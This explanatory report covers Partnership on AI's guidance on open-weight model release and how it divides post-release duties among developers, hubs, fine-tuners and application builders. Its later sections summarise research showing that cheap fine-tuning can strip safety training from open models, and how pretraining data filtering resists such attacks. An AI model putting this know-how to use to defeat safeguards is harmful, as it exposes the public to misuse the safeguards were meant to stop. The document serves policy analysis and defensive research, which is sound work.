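# Partnership on AI's guidance on dividing responsibility for open-weight AI models after release

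## Open-weight models, the actors around them, and Partnership on AI

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter, because the organisation that trained it has published its weights. Partnership on AI (PAI) is a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, civil society groups and universities. It has published guidance on releasing such models safely since 2023, and on who should be responsible for what after release since 2024. Dividing responsibility after release is the harder problem, because by then the model may be running on thousands of machines whose owners have never dealt with the organisation that made it.

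### What a developer gives up with the weights

In practice, a model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model does well on its training data. The software that runs the finished weights is generic and mostly free, so anyone who has the file more or less has the model. PAI's documents deal with foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Chatbots and image generators are usually built on foundation models.

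A developer that wants to keep control of its model offers it through an API (application programming interface). The weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. The developer can log requests and close the account of someone who asks for help with fraud. If it discovers a new kind of harmful request, it can change the model to refuse it, and every customer gets the changed version at once. It can also withdraw the model.

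A developer loses all of these powers over a model once someone downloads it. When people run the weights at home, the developer has no activity to log and no accounts to close. It can publish an improved version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it. To withdraw the model, the developer can only remove the file from its own site. Partnership on AI concedes in a note to its October 2023 guidance, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, that developers will "in effect be unable to decommission" what others build on released weights.

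Release lets almost anyone use, study and customise a model, as Klyman wrote in *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* (2023). PAI's report *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, July 2024) credits open models with more accountability and competition, and with safety research that would otherwise be difficult. The same access lets people remove safeguards, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples. A developer's own safety training adjusts the weights, and more training can undo those adjustments. A filter that runs as a separate program is even easier to defeat, because the user can leave it switched off. Fine-tuning takes some expertise, and it can also make a model safer. But many open models run on fairly cheap hardware, where nobody can directly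 watch what they are doing.

The contrast between open and closed models can be overstated. People also use prompts to get around the safeguards on API models, and some developers let customers fine-tune through the API. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge this, and place the difference in how directly, and potentially how fast, a developer can respond. A developer that publishes a model's weights can also run the model as a service, with logs and accounts like any other. Control depends on whose machine the model runs on. A closed model runs on machines the developer owns or rents. An open one could run on a start-up's server or someone's personal laptop, and guidance addressed only to developers won't cover either case.

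### Four kinds of actor

Srikumar and colleagues therefore divide the work among four kinds of actor. The table gives a plain name for each, PAI's own term, and one of PAI's examples.

| Actor | PAI's term | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model provider | Trains the original model and releases its weights | Meta, with Llama 3 |
| Hub | Model hosting service | Hosts models for download, or runs them for users | Hugging Face |
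| Fine-tuner | Model adapter | Trains a released model further or otherwise adapts it | The makers of Meditron, a version of Llama for medicine |
| Application builder | Application developer | Puts a model into a product or service | Meta again, with its Meta AI chatbot on the web |

Meta, for example, trains Llama and publishes the weights, and Hugging Face hosts a copy that people can find and download. The makers of Meditron trained a Llama model further for medical use, which makes Meditron a derivative model, and they can put its weights on a hub too. PAI names no application that uses Meditron, but a software company could use it to build an assistant that answers doctors' questions about drug doses.

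If the assistant started recommending a dangerous dose, the software company would be best placed to notice, provided it kept logs, and could switch the assistant off. But it could not easily tell whether the fault lay in its own instructions, in Meditron's medical training or in Llama. The Meditron team could correct its model, but someone would first have to tell them about the fault, and the company would then have to install the correction. Hugging Face could remove the faulty files, which would stop new downloads from its site but would not affect the company's existing copy. Meta knows the most about Llama but might well never hear about the problem.

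That case is easy because everyone in it means well. But someone who strips Llama's safeguards to write fraudulent emails doesn't need an application builder, and after downloading the model once, they don't need a model hub either.

Srikumar and colleagues stress that the value chain, their name for all the actors between a model's training and its use, does not run in a straight line like this sequence. Often nobody fine-tunes the model, and one company may fill several places, as Meta does in the table. A hub can monitor models much as an application builder can, but only if it runs them for its users rather than just serving the files. The full map of the chain also includes chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, app stores, social networks and end users, none of whom appears in the report's table of measures. Srikumar and colleagues cite research suggesting that in a chain this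 complicated, responsibilities can be overlooked.

### Who Partnership on AI is

PAI was founded by the companies it now advises. On 28 September 2016 DeepMind announced that it had formed the organisation with Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Suleyman wrote in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016) that the aim was to provide a forum for open discussion and to formulate best practices on the ethical questions AI raises.

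Those companies and Apple gave PAI multi-year grants at the start, and every for-profit partner still makes an annual contribution. PAI's *Transparency and Governance* describes several arrangements meant to limit funders' influence. The bylaws require as many directors from non-profits as from companies. Companies give their main funding for general operations and cannot tie it to a project. The board approves the overall strategy but does not decide the conclusions of individual research. In its review of 2025, PAI said that 53% of its revenue came from companies and the rest from philanthropic funders. It is small by industry standards, with revenue of $9.0 million in 2024 and $6.5 million in 2023, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*.

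Early in 2024 PAI counted more than 100 partner organisations in 14 countries. The partner list in its 2025 review includes Meta, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, alongside non-profits such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the child-safety group Thorn. Anthropic is not on the list, nor are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, or Hugging Face and Civitai, both of which PAI uses as examples of hubs. Much of the audience for PAI's guidance on open-weight models therefore has no formal tie to PAI.

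Joining PAI would bind them to little. PAI can bring people together and publish the results, but its account of its own governance mentions no power to audit or punish partners. In September 2026, some of the same companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were working on a self-regulatory organisation for AI, as Digital Journal reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers and can fine them or bar them from the industry.

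The digital rights organisation Access Now concluded that this was not enough and resigned in October 2020, about a year after joining. The two may have been a poor match from the start, since Access Now had written on joining that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and needed binding safeguards. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role within PAI was shrinking. It had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It added that the partners' views differed too radically for their joint output to be useful to an organisation that wanted red lines. Access Now was campaigning for a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and PAI had taken no position on such a ban.

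Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, answered in an interview with VentureBeat (2020) that changing industry practice takes a long time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She saw early signs of incremental change among corporate members and pointed to Facebook and Microsoft's part in a challenge on detecting deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people). She declined to name the companies involved in PAI's work on fairness. On facial recognition, she said PAI decides case by case where it can have the most impact.

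This does not really answer the main criticism. Entering a challenge is less than changing a product, and outsiders cannot check a change at a company nobody will name. But Access Now left three years before the guidance on foundation models appeared, and its sharpest disagreement was about surveillance. Its letter is evidence about how much PAI could influence its corporate members in 2020, which matters for any voluntary guidance, but not about the quality of this guidance.

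### How the documents came about

VentureBeat also observed that PAI rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers. For the 2023 guidance, however, PAI lists all fifteen people in the working group with their employers. The work grew out of committee meetings in 2022 and formally began in April 2023 with a workshop that PAI held with IBM. The working group continued it over the summer. Eight of the fifteen came from companies (Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), but none came from Hugging Face or Civitai. Five came from universities, research institutes and policy groups, and two from PAI itself.

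A disclaimer below the list states that readers should not take the guidance as the view of the contributors or their organisations. This matters when judging a company's later conduct. For example, a Meta employee helped write the guidance, but that did not commit Meta to following it.

PAI released the guidance in London on 24 October 2023, a week before the British government's summit on AI safety. In its press release, Partnership on AI (2023) described the guidance as "guidelines for voluntary action". The release included eight messages of support, all from people on PAI's board, its committees or the working group, so they are little evidence of how others received the guidance.

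The 22 guidelines in this first version are for developers. PAI said it focused on them because they have outsized influence and had little regulation or shared practice to follow. A table on the guidance's website describes the wider ecosystem, including cloud companies, data providers, application builders and consumers, but it has no row for hubs or fine-tuners. PAI said it would next explore how to share responsibility along the value chain. It took public comments until 15 January 2024 and expected to publish an update that spring.

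Meanwhile, a US executive order of October 2023 had directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, to study models with widely available weights. In its submission to the agency, Partnership on AI argued that special restrictions on open models make sense only where the evidence shows a marginal risk, meaning a risk beyond what closed models already pose. It noted that open releases cannot be reversed and are difficult to monitor afterwards, which might bear on that risk. For the most capable new models, it repeated its 2023 advice to start with staged rollouts and restricted access before considering an open release. It also urged the agency to encourage voluntary frameworks such as its own.

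On 11 April 2024, PAI and GitHub, the code-sharing platform that Microsoft owns, held a workshop on safeguards for open models. GitHub had a stake in the outcome because developers share models and model components on its site. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* says the company wanted a map of the actors because policymakers often understand companies that do everything themselves, and the controls an API offers, better than they understand open collaboration.

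The report that followed on 11 July 2024 divides fifteen measures among the four kinds of actor. Srikumar and colleagues thank about two dozen people for attending the workshop or reviewing the text, including staff of Microsoft, IBM, Cohere, Mozilla and Thorn. The list, which may be incomplete, includes nobody from Meta or Google, whose Llama and Gemma models the report uses as examples, and again nobody from Hugging Face or Civitai. Apart from GitHub, the best-known hubs seem to have contributed little to the report's guidance for hubs.

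In November 2024 PAI condensed its guidance into three checklists. It presented them in *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* as lessons for the European officials then drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI. One checklist covers "Advanced" models that a developer releases openly. PAI's "Advanced" category includes chatbots and image generators, but not models well beyond the current state of the art. This checklist, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), carries over the measures of the July report. In it PAI credits the public comments with showing that it needed to look beyond developers, although its 2023 plans already included sharing responsibility. PAI's page for this work, *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, lists nothing later than 26 November 2024.

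## The 2023 guidance: what it asks of a developer that releases weights

To use the October 2023 guidance, a developer selects a type of model and a type of release in a short form on the website of Partnership on AI (PAI), and the site returns the guidelines PAI recommends for that combination. Of the 22 possible guidelines, five apply to research and development, six to the period before release, four to the period after it, and seven to effects on society, such as fair pay for the people who label training data.

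### The grid of models and releases

The developer chooses one of three model types on the form. A "Specialized" model does one narrow job and could do little harm outside it; PAI's example is a music generator. An "Advanced" model generates text, images, sound or video, or works in a narrow field such as biology where misuse could be serious. A "Frontier" model is general-purpose and goes significantly beyond the current state of the art. If a model seems to fit two types, the developer should choose the more capable one.

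There are four types of release. In an open release, the developer publishes at least the weights. In a restricted release, people can use the model only through an API or a similar controlled service. A research release shares demonstrations and experiments that would need much more work before commercial use. In closed development, only staff and a few outside testers have access. A developer that widens access in phases should fill in the form for the current phase and revisit the form at the next phase.

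The table shows how many guidelines the website returns for each combination.

| Model type | Open | Restricted | Research | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | 10 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Advanced | 19 | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| Frontier | none | 22 | 13 | 8 |

The number of guidelines mostly rises with a model's capability but not from restricted to open release, although Partnership on AI (PAI) says the guidelines become more extensive with both capability and availability. An Advanced model gets the same 19 guidelines whether its release is restricted or open. A Specialized model gets one fewer if it is open, because PAI leaves out the guideline on supporting outside inspection. Perhaps PAI thought anyone could inspect published weights, but the guideline also covers training data, which developers often keep private.

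Counting guidelines misses some differences, because the text under each guideline also changes with the type of model and release. PAI divides that text into "baseline" practices, which are the suggested minimum, and "recommended" practices, which go further. For example, PAI suggests that developers test their safeguards before release by trying to undo the model's safety training with further training. This practice is baseline for an open Advanced model, recommended for an open Specialized model, and not listed for an Advanced model behind an API. It is one of the few places where PAI asks more of a developer because the weights will be public.

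### After the release of an Advanced model

Most open-weight chatbots and image generators fall under "Advanced", so this part of the guidance matters most in practice. Four guidelines cover the period after release.

PAI asks a developer that has published a model's weights to monitor what people say about the model, whereas a developer with an API should monitor how people use it. PAI suggests reading public feedback in forums and on sites like GitHub for signs of misuse, unfairness or poor performance. The developer should also decide in advance how to respond, for example by telling partners about a significant incident or ending support for the model. PAI classes all of these as baseline practices. People who use a model for fraud have little reason to post about it, so reading feedback will probably catch honest mistakes more often than crimes.

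PAI says the developer should set up secure channels for outsiders to report safety incidents, and let its own staff report them too. The developer should also notify "appropriate regulators and partners" of critical incidents "according to established criteria". PAI does not name the regulators or supply the criteria, and it says in a note that baseline responsibilities in this area are still emerging. As a recommended practice, the developer can contribute anonymised data to shared records of incidents. PAI lists the same practices for models behind an API, where the developer can check a report against its logs. When someone has downloaded the weights, the developer may have to rely on the reporter's account alone.

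PAI's decommissioning guideline for API models asks for criteria on when to restrict a model to fewer uses, suspend it for repairs or retire it permanently. A developer can't do any of these with weights that other people hold, so the open version asks when the developer would stop hosting the model and when it would change the licence to limit or forbid further use. In a note to this guideline, PAI concedes that developers cannot decommission what others build. A new licence might make a company with lawyers stop using the model, but it wouldn't stop someone who ignored the old licence from running a copy on a laptop. PAI also recommends that developers keep monitoring retired models for harm and security flaws, which makes sense if people are still running them.

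For transparency reporting, the guidance's baseline is only to join other organisations in developing a common reporting standard. Publishing regular reports on usage and violations is a recommended practice, so a developer can meet the baseline without publishing one. The same is true for API models, but a developer of open weights would also struggle to compile such a report, since the usage it can see is mostly on its own services.

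Open release also changes the pre-release guideline on restricting unsafe uses. With an API, the developer can check who its customers are, limit how many requests they send, filter content and keep testing these controls. For open weights, PAI's baseline practices are instead to publish a use-restricted licence, which forbids listed harmful uses, and to build in safety features that users cannot easily remove after release.

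Probably no one can reliably do the latter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reports that a few steps of fine-tuning can often undo current methods for making models refuse harmful requests. The attacker doesn't need to collect harmful training examples, because the model can write them. Taken literally, then, PAI's suggested minimum would rule out most open releases of Advanced models. PAI can hardly have meant that, since it wrote 19 guidelines for such releases, but it doesn't say how durable a safeguard has to be.

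Partnership on AI (2024) argued in its submission to the US telecommunications agency that safeguards against harmful synthetic media are worth having even if they depend on well-meaning actors, because they add friction that slows the media's spread. This argument is plausible for casual misuse, but much less so for someone determined to get around the safeguards who has the skill to fine-tune a model, especially if that person then shares the result.

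PAI asks much less of a developer releasing a Specialized model, dropping the guidelines on incident reporting, decommissioning and transparency reports. It sets no baseline practices for monitoring and only recommends that the developer consider "lightweight" monitoring of user feedback. The developer's only continuing minimum duty towards users is to give them a channel for feedback. Monitoring is also optional for a Specialized model behind an API, so the leniency comes from the model's rating rather than its openness.

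A model's rating isn't always obvious. PAI uses music generators as its example of a Specialized model but lists voice impersonation under Advanced, so a music generator that can imitate a real singer seems to fit both. Under PAI's rule for doubtful cases, it would count as Advanced, and its developer would have nine more guidelines to follow.

### Hubs and fine-tuners in the 2023 text

All these duties fall on the developer. The 2023 table of actors has no row for hubs or fine-tuners. Elsewhere, the guidance mentions model-sharing sites as places where a developer can read feedback. It also lists fine-tuned versions of existing models under "research release", but PAI defines that as restricted sharing and excludes small individual projects from it.

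If a hobbyist removes the safeguards from an image generator and uploads the result to a hub, the guidance makes no recommendations for the hobbyist, whose project is too small, or for the hub, which isn't in the table. The original developer can stop hosting its own model, but it cannot remove the modified copy from someone else's site.

### Frontier models with open weights

If a developer selects "Frontier" and "Open Access", the form returns two short paragraphs and no guidelines. In the first, Partnership on AI advises developers to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they are confident in their risk management. In the second, it explains that frontier models may have capabilities that nobody has tested enough in use, and adds that open access "may become viable if adequate safeguards are demonstrated".

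Boucher, a blogger with a background in trust and safety, tried this combination soon after the launch and took the answer to mean "don't do that". A developer that accepts the advice can start with a restricted release and follow all 22 guidelines. But if it returns to the form when it is ready to publish the weights, it gets the same two paragraphs. They don't specify which safeguards would be adequate or who would judge them.

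PAI also sets no minimum for monitoring or incident reporting for a developer that rejects its advice and releases the weights immediately, although it sets one for less capable models. PAI may have worried that instructions for a release it advises against would look like permission. But people affected by a rash release need somewhere to report problems at least as much as anyone else does, and PAI could have asked developers to provide this without endorsing the release.

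PAI did not fill the gap in 2024. In the July report, Srikumar and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds that might weigh against open release. Of the three checklists PAI published that November, the two for Frontier models cover only restricted and closed release.

PAI recommends against initially releasing the most capable foundation models openly, but explicitly allows for open release later. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), summarises PAI as "recommending against open release for the most capable foundation models". This overstates PAI's opposition because it leaves out the word "initially". In its 2024 submission, PAI said that developers should not release Frontier models openly without first probing for risks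 and assessing how well their mitigations work.

HAI's summary also wrongly treats "Frontier" as meaning the best models available. PAI lists GPT-4, then the leading public model, as Advanced, and it offers 19 guidelines for releasing Advanced models openly. In an endorsement PAI quoted at launch, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research and vice-chair of PAI's board, praised the guidance as a framework for building and deploying models "through an open approach". She was not an independent judge, but Meta would have had little reason to praise a general recommendation against releasing weights. HAI's summary is a fair account of PAI's advice for the first release of a model well ahead of its competitors, but it is wrong about PAI's view of capable open models in general.

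### Which category an open-weight agent falls into

PAI counts a model as Frontier if it meets any of four criteria. Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, illustrates how the criteria apply. Moonshot announced it in mid-July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis.

The first criterion is whether the model is significantly more capable than the current state of the art. Kimi K3 probably isn't, since it only came close to the scores of closed models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

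PAI also asks whether the model's size or computing needs greatly exceed current standards. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes it as the first open model in its size class. It is hard to tell whether it is unusually large among all models, because developers of closed models rarely publish their sizes. Another criterion is "self-learning capabilities exceeding current AI", which PAI does not define.

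The remaining criterion, which is much easier to apply, covers models whose developer lets them execute commands or act directly in the real world through the interfaces or applications the developer releases. Kimi K3 is an agent, meaning it can use other software to carry out a task over many steps. Moonshot AI advertises that the model can operate terminal tools, which run commands on a computer, and can sustain long engineering sessions "with minimal human oversight". The company also published tools for running agents at scale.

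Under the 2023 wording, a model needs to meet only one criterion to count as a Frontier model, so Kimi K3 is one. Its developer would get the two paragraphs but no guidelines.

This result is awkward because Kimi K3 does not fit PAI's general description of a Frontier model as one that significantly advances the state of the art. In 2023 a model that could act on its own was unusual, and PAI could reasonably treat that ability as a warning sign. Leading models now usually have it. The standard for advancing the state of the art rises as models improve, but the criterion about acting in the real world is fixed. A strict reader would therefore put many ordinary open-weight models in the one combination for which PAI wrote no guidelines.

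In November 2024, Partnership on AI (PAI) made this result less certain by writing that a model "could be considered" Frontier if it meets "at least some" of the criteria, which might mean more than one. But the problem remains, because the same text explicitly mentions "agentic AI" and PAI's rule for doubtful cases still favours the higher category. The criterion also depends on the interfaces and applications that the developer releases, so a developer that published only the weights might escape it, even though anyone could then connect the model to a terminal.

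### Marginal risk

A more basic objection is that PAI's grid sorts models by capability, when a very capable model can add little risk. Bommasani and colleagues argue that decisions about open models should depend on marginal risk, meaning the risk they add compared with closed models and older tools such as search engines.

Bommasani and colleagues found only limited evidence of marginal risk in several of the areas that worry people most. Some studies had concluded that language models could help someone make a biological weapon, but the group replied that the same information was on Wikipedia and in scientific publications, and that an attacker would still need a laboratory and the expertise to use it. They thought the main difficulty with disinformation was spreading it, which depends more on social networks than on the model used to write it. These judgements were about the models of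 2023, which were far weaker than today's.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a method with six steps, which are listed in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). The analyst specifies a threat, estimates the risk that would exist without open models, and examines existing defences. The analyst then considers the evidence on how much releasing the weights adds to the risk, assesses how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

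People can already write emails that trick a particular person into opening a harmful file, for example, either by hand or with a closed model, and security software can look for the file whoever wrote the message. Showing that an open model can write a convincing email would therefore prove little. The analyst would need evidence that cheaper writing leads to more successful attacks, or that existing defences cannot handle the volume. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research was not yet good enough to measure marginal risk, and that the findings of earlier studies often conflicted because the studies covered different steps and made different assumptions.

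The objection is a problem for PAI's Frontier advice, which rests on what a new model might do and requires no evidence that open weights would add harm. It also suggests that PAI's focus was misplaced. The best-documented harms from open models in 2023 were sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. The image generators used to make them take far less computing power to train than large language models. PAI's grid classes them as Advanced models, for which open release is acceptable. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, by the same authors as the Stanford brief, says that the platforms where people share such material are probably a better target than the models. It gives the example of Civitai, which is a hub, a type of actor missing from PAI's table.

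Partnership on AI's 2024 submission accepts marginal risk as the test for special restrictions on open models. Its reply concerns what to do before anyone can apply that test. Partnership on AI argued that Frontier models carry more "unknown unknowns" because dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly. The method of Kapoor and colleagues starts with a specific threat, which nobody can identify if the capability behind it hasn't been found. A period of restricted access gives people time to look for such capabilities while the developer can still withdraw the model. If they find nothing serious, the developer can publish the weights later. Researchers and small companies that depend on open weights have to wait in the meantime, but a delay can be reversed if it proves mistaken, unlike a release.

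Tse and colleagues also use marginal risk, but they point out that assessing one model at a time can miss how small increases add up over successive releases, even if each one looks acceptable. For example, if each new open model raises some risk by 5% over its predecessor's level, the risk is about 63% higher after ten releases. They therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time.

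The case for restricting access first is stronger than the objection implies, at least for models that are ahead of all others. It doesn't justify keeping the weights closed indefinitely, and PAI never claimed that it did. But PAI's advice lacks a way to tell when the restriction should end. Tse and colleagues are somewhat more definite. Before release, they call for outside audits and the most intensive testing if a model is ahead of the best closed models, standard evaluations if it is level with them, and lighter checks if it is well behind. Kimi K3 would probably need the standard evaluations.

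The framework also describes a release that followed roughly the order PAI recommends. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is partly Z.AI's account of its own conduct, since its staff helped write the framework, but it shows that a developer can restrict access first and still release the weights later.

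## The 2024 report: fifteen measures divided among four kinds of actor

The 2023 guidance put every duty on the developer, which loses most of its control once the weights are public. In their July 2024 report, Srikumar and colleagues took many of their measures from that guidance but divided the duties among developers, hubs, fine-tuners and application builders.

### The map of actors

The report's map of the value chain has nine kinds of actor, four of which share the measures. The other five are suppliers of computing power, suppliers of data, distribution platforms such as Facebook, end users, and organisations that test models or supply tools for managing them. This last kind can work at several stages.

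Srikumar and colleagues illustrate the division with nonconsensual sexual images of real people. Developers can keep such material out of their training data, and both developers and fine-tuners can add filters. Hubs can enforce rules against models tailored to produce the images. Application builders can add detection tools and a way for users to report the images, and social networks can limit how far they spread. No single step would be enough, but together they make the images harder to produce and share.

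PAI also distinguishes reckless use, by careless or badly informed people, from deliberate misuse, such as stripping out a model's safeguards. It suggests that misuse may call for protections outside AI, such as better security at biological laboratories. So PAI does not claim that its fifteen measures would stop a determined criminal. A fraudster has no reason to read better documentation, for example, though it might well help a start-up rushing to build a medical chatbot.

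### Who is responsible for what

Every measure has at least one primary actor, which is responsible for it. Some also have secondary actors, which should consider, adapt or support it. The measures fall into three groups: preventing harm before a model is in use, detecting misuse afterwards, and responding to misuse. The table lists all fifteen in shortened form. Its last column gives the first verb in PAI's description of each measure, as a rough guide to how firmly PAI asks for it.

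| Group | Measure | Primary actors | Secondary actors | Opening verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Source and filter training data responsibly | Developers | Fine-tuners | should |
| Prevent | Run internal and external safety evaluations | Developers | Fine-tuners, application builders | can |
| Prevent | Disclose that content is AI-generated | Developers, application builders | None | can |
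| Prevent | Provide guidance and tools for later users | Developers | Fine-tuners | can |
| Prevent | Publish a use-restricted licence | Developers | None | can |
| Prevent | Moderate hosted models | Hubs | None | could |
| Prevent | Add safety measures for the specific use | Fine-tuners, application builders | None | should |
| Prevent | Release in stages | Developers | None | could |
| Prevent | Build durable safeguards into the model | Developers | Fine-tuners | can |
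| Prevent | Add a digital signature or "fingerprint" | Developers | None | can |
| Detect | Monitor misuse, unintended use and feedback | Developers, application builders | Fine-tuners, hubs | could |
| Detect | Set up incident reporting channels | Developers, hubs, application builders | Fine-tuners | should |
| Respond | Enforce consequences for violations | Hubs, application builders | None | should |
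| Respond | Set decommissioning and incident response policies | Developers, hubs | Fine-tuners | should |
| Respond | Develop and follow transparency reporting standards | Developers, hubs, application builders | None | could |

Counting the roles gives the following totals. The post-release duties are the five measures under "detect" and "respond".

| Actor | Primary, all fifteen measures | Primary, five post-release duties | Secondary, all fifteen measures |
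|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Application builders | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Hubs | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Fine-tuners | 1 | 0 | 7 |

Developers have the largest share overall because ten of the fifteen measures are preventive, and most of those depend on how someone trains or releases the original model. After release, developers, hubs and application builders have equal shares.

The counts depend a little on how PAI sorted the measures. For example, PAI lists moderating hosted models under "prevent", although a hub does much of that work after a model is public. Fine-tuners are not primary actors for any post-release duty, but the examples for their one primary measure, safety for the specific use, include monitoring and incident response. PAI also says hubs could share some of the work of providing guidance by making developers' documents easier to find. The table leaves this out because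 PAI does not formally list hubs as a secondary actor for that measure.

Fine-tuners mostly have secondary roles, which are weak, since PAI's summary table marks them with a question mark meaning "merits exploration". Srikumar and colleagues expected fine-tuning to deserve closer attention from policymakers as the field matured, because changes to a model could introduce new risks. That is a reason to define fine-tuners' duties early, but the report mostly leaves them for later.

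Only five of the fifteen descriptions open with "should", and nine of the developers' twelve open with "can" or "could". The choice of verb may not mean much, since PAI's description of monitoring moves from "could" to "should" within two sentences. But the report does not specify the minimum expected of a company. In 2023 PAI separated baseline practices from recommended ones, and in 2024 it dropped the distinction for these measures.

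PAI presented the division as provisional. It called the result an "initial workshop consensus" in the title of its summary table, and it listed which actors are best suited to particular measures among the report's open questions. PAI's blog post *From Code to Consumer* describes the report as a starting point for discussion.

### Measures before release

The most specific preventive measure concerns child sexual abuse material in training data. PAI says developers should compare their data with databases of known material, remove any matches and report them to bodies such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Developers should also keep images of children apart from adult sexual content, so that a model is less likely to learn to combine the two. PAI warns that filtering a large dataset takes money and expertise, and that people may deliberately slip harmful material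 past the filters.

On evaluations, PAI relays a suggestion that open models should meet a higher standard than closed ones. It also repeats its 2023 advice that developers test their own safeguards by trying to undo them through fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey that builds partly on PAI's report, found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no such tests.

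PAI has little confidence in use-restricted licences. Usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce one, and they may have no budget for it. The terms can conflict or be ambiguous. Such licences also break with the open-source tradition of allowing any use, which might drive people towards models with fewer restrictions. If the most careful developers publish the strictest licences, the safest models could attract less use and investment. This is plausible at least for companies whose lawyers review licences.

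Hubs could moderate the models they host by providing structured complaint forms, reviewing complaints and interpreting licences consistently. PAI suggests that hubs could instead, or as well, review some models before hosting them. It admits that this would fit poorly with software development, where people upload new versions often and some projects are public from their first day. Prior review might also turn a hub from a neutral platform into a publisher, which PAI says would raise further concerns. A more basic weakness is that PAI describes reviewing a model's documentation and guidance, which can be well written even if someone has modified the model to do harm.

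PAI recommends that fine-tuners and application builders fit their safeguards to the intended use, for example with filters for a particular application. Its main concern about this measure is cost, especially for small organisations.

Srikumar and colleagues repeat the 2023 advice on staged release for Frontier models. They describe a possible sequence in which a developer releases the model to a few trusted partners, then to a wider group of researchers and developers, and finally to the public. A developer could also publish other components, such as training data or evaluation tools, and hold back the weights. Someone could leak the weights even from a small early release, after which the later stages make little difference.

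### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

PAI lists content filters and limits on what a model can produce as "durable" safeguards. It also urges developers to invest in research on safety features that are hard to remove, including models that would break if someone tried to remove their safeguards. PAI said in 2024 that this research was at a fairly early stage.

Safeguards that developers add after the main training are still fragile. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight language models and could modify all of them to get around their safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of new defences often claim that these resist fine-tuning on thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold for only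 several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

Better results have come from controlling what a model learns in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. A simple search flagged documents containing suspicious terms. In the strictest version, the team removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small model reviewed some of the flagged documents so that harmless ones could stay. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

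The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterwards. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

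In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered most medical text out of the training data. At regular intervals during training, they also adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make the model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. For their largest model, with about a billion parameters, the attacker would need about 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and about 2.1 million, roughly 20 times as many, after filtering and weight adjustments. For their smallest model, adding the adjustments only tripled the number of tokens needed, so the method may work better as models grow.

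The absolute numbers are less reassuring. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so 2.1 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the largest model's training data. Kimi K3 is more than 2,000 times the size of that model, and nobody knows whether the trend continues that far.

A filtered model resisted 300 million tokens of training in one study and only 100,000 in the other, but the studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked the model questions about specialised biology. The other study measured how well the model predicted medical papers, and a model can probably get better at that quickly just by picking up their style and vocabulary.

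Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, according to Casper and colleagues, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. A model that can write a polite business email can probably write a fraudulent one, and no developer could filter out business emails without ruining the model. Casper and colleagues also conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make doing so burdensome. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although finding suitable training text might be harder.

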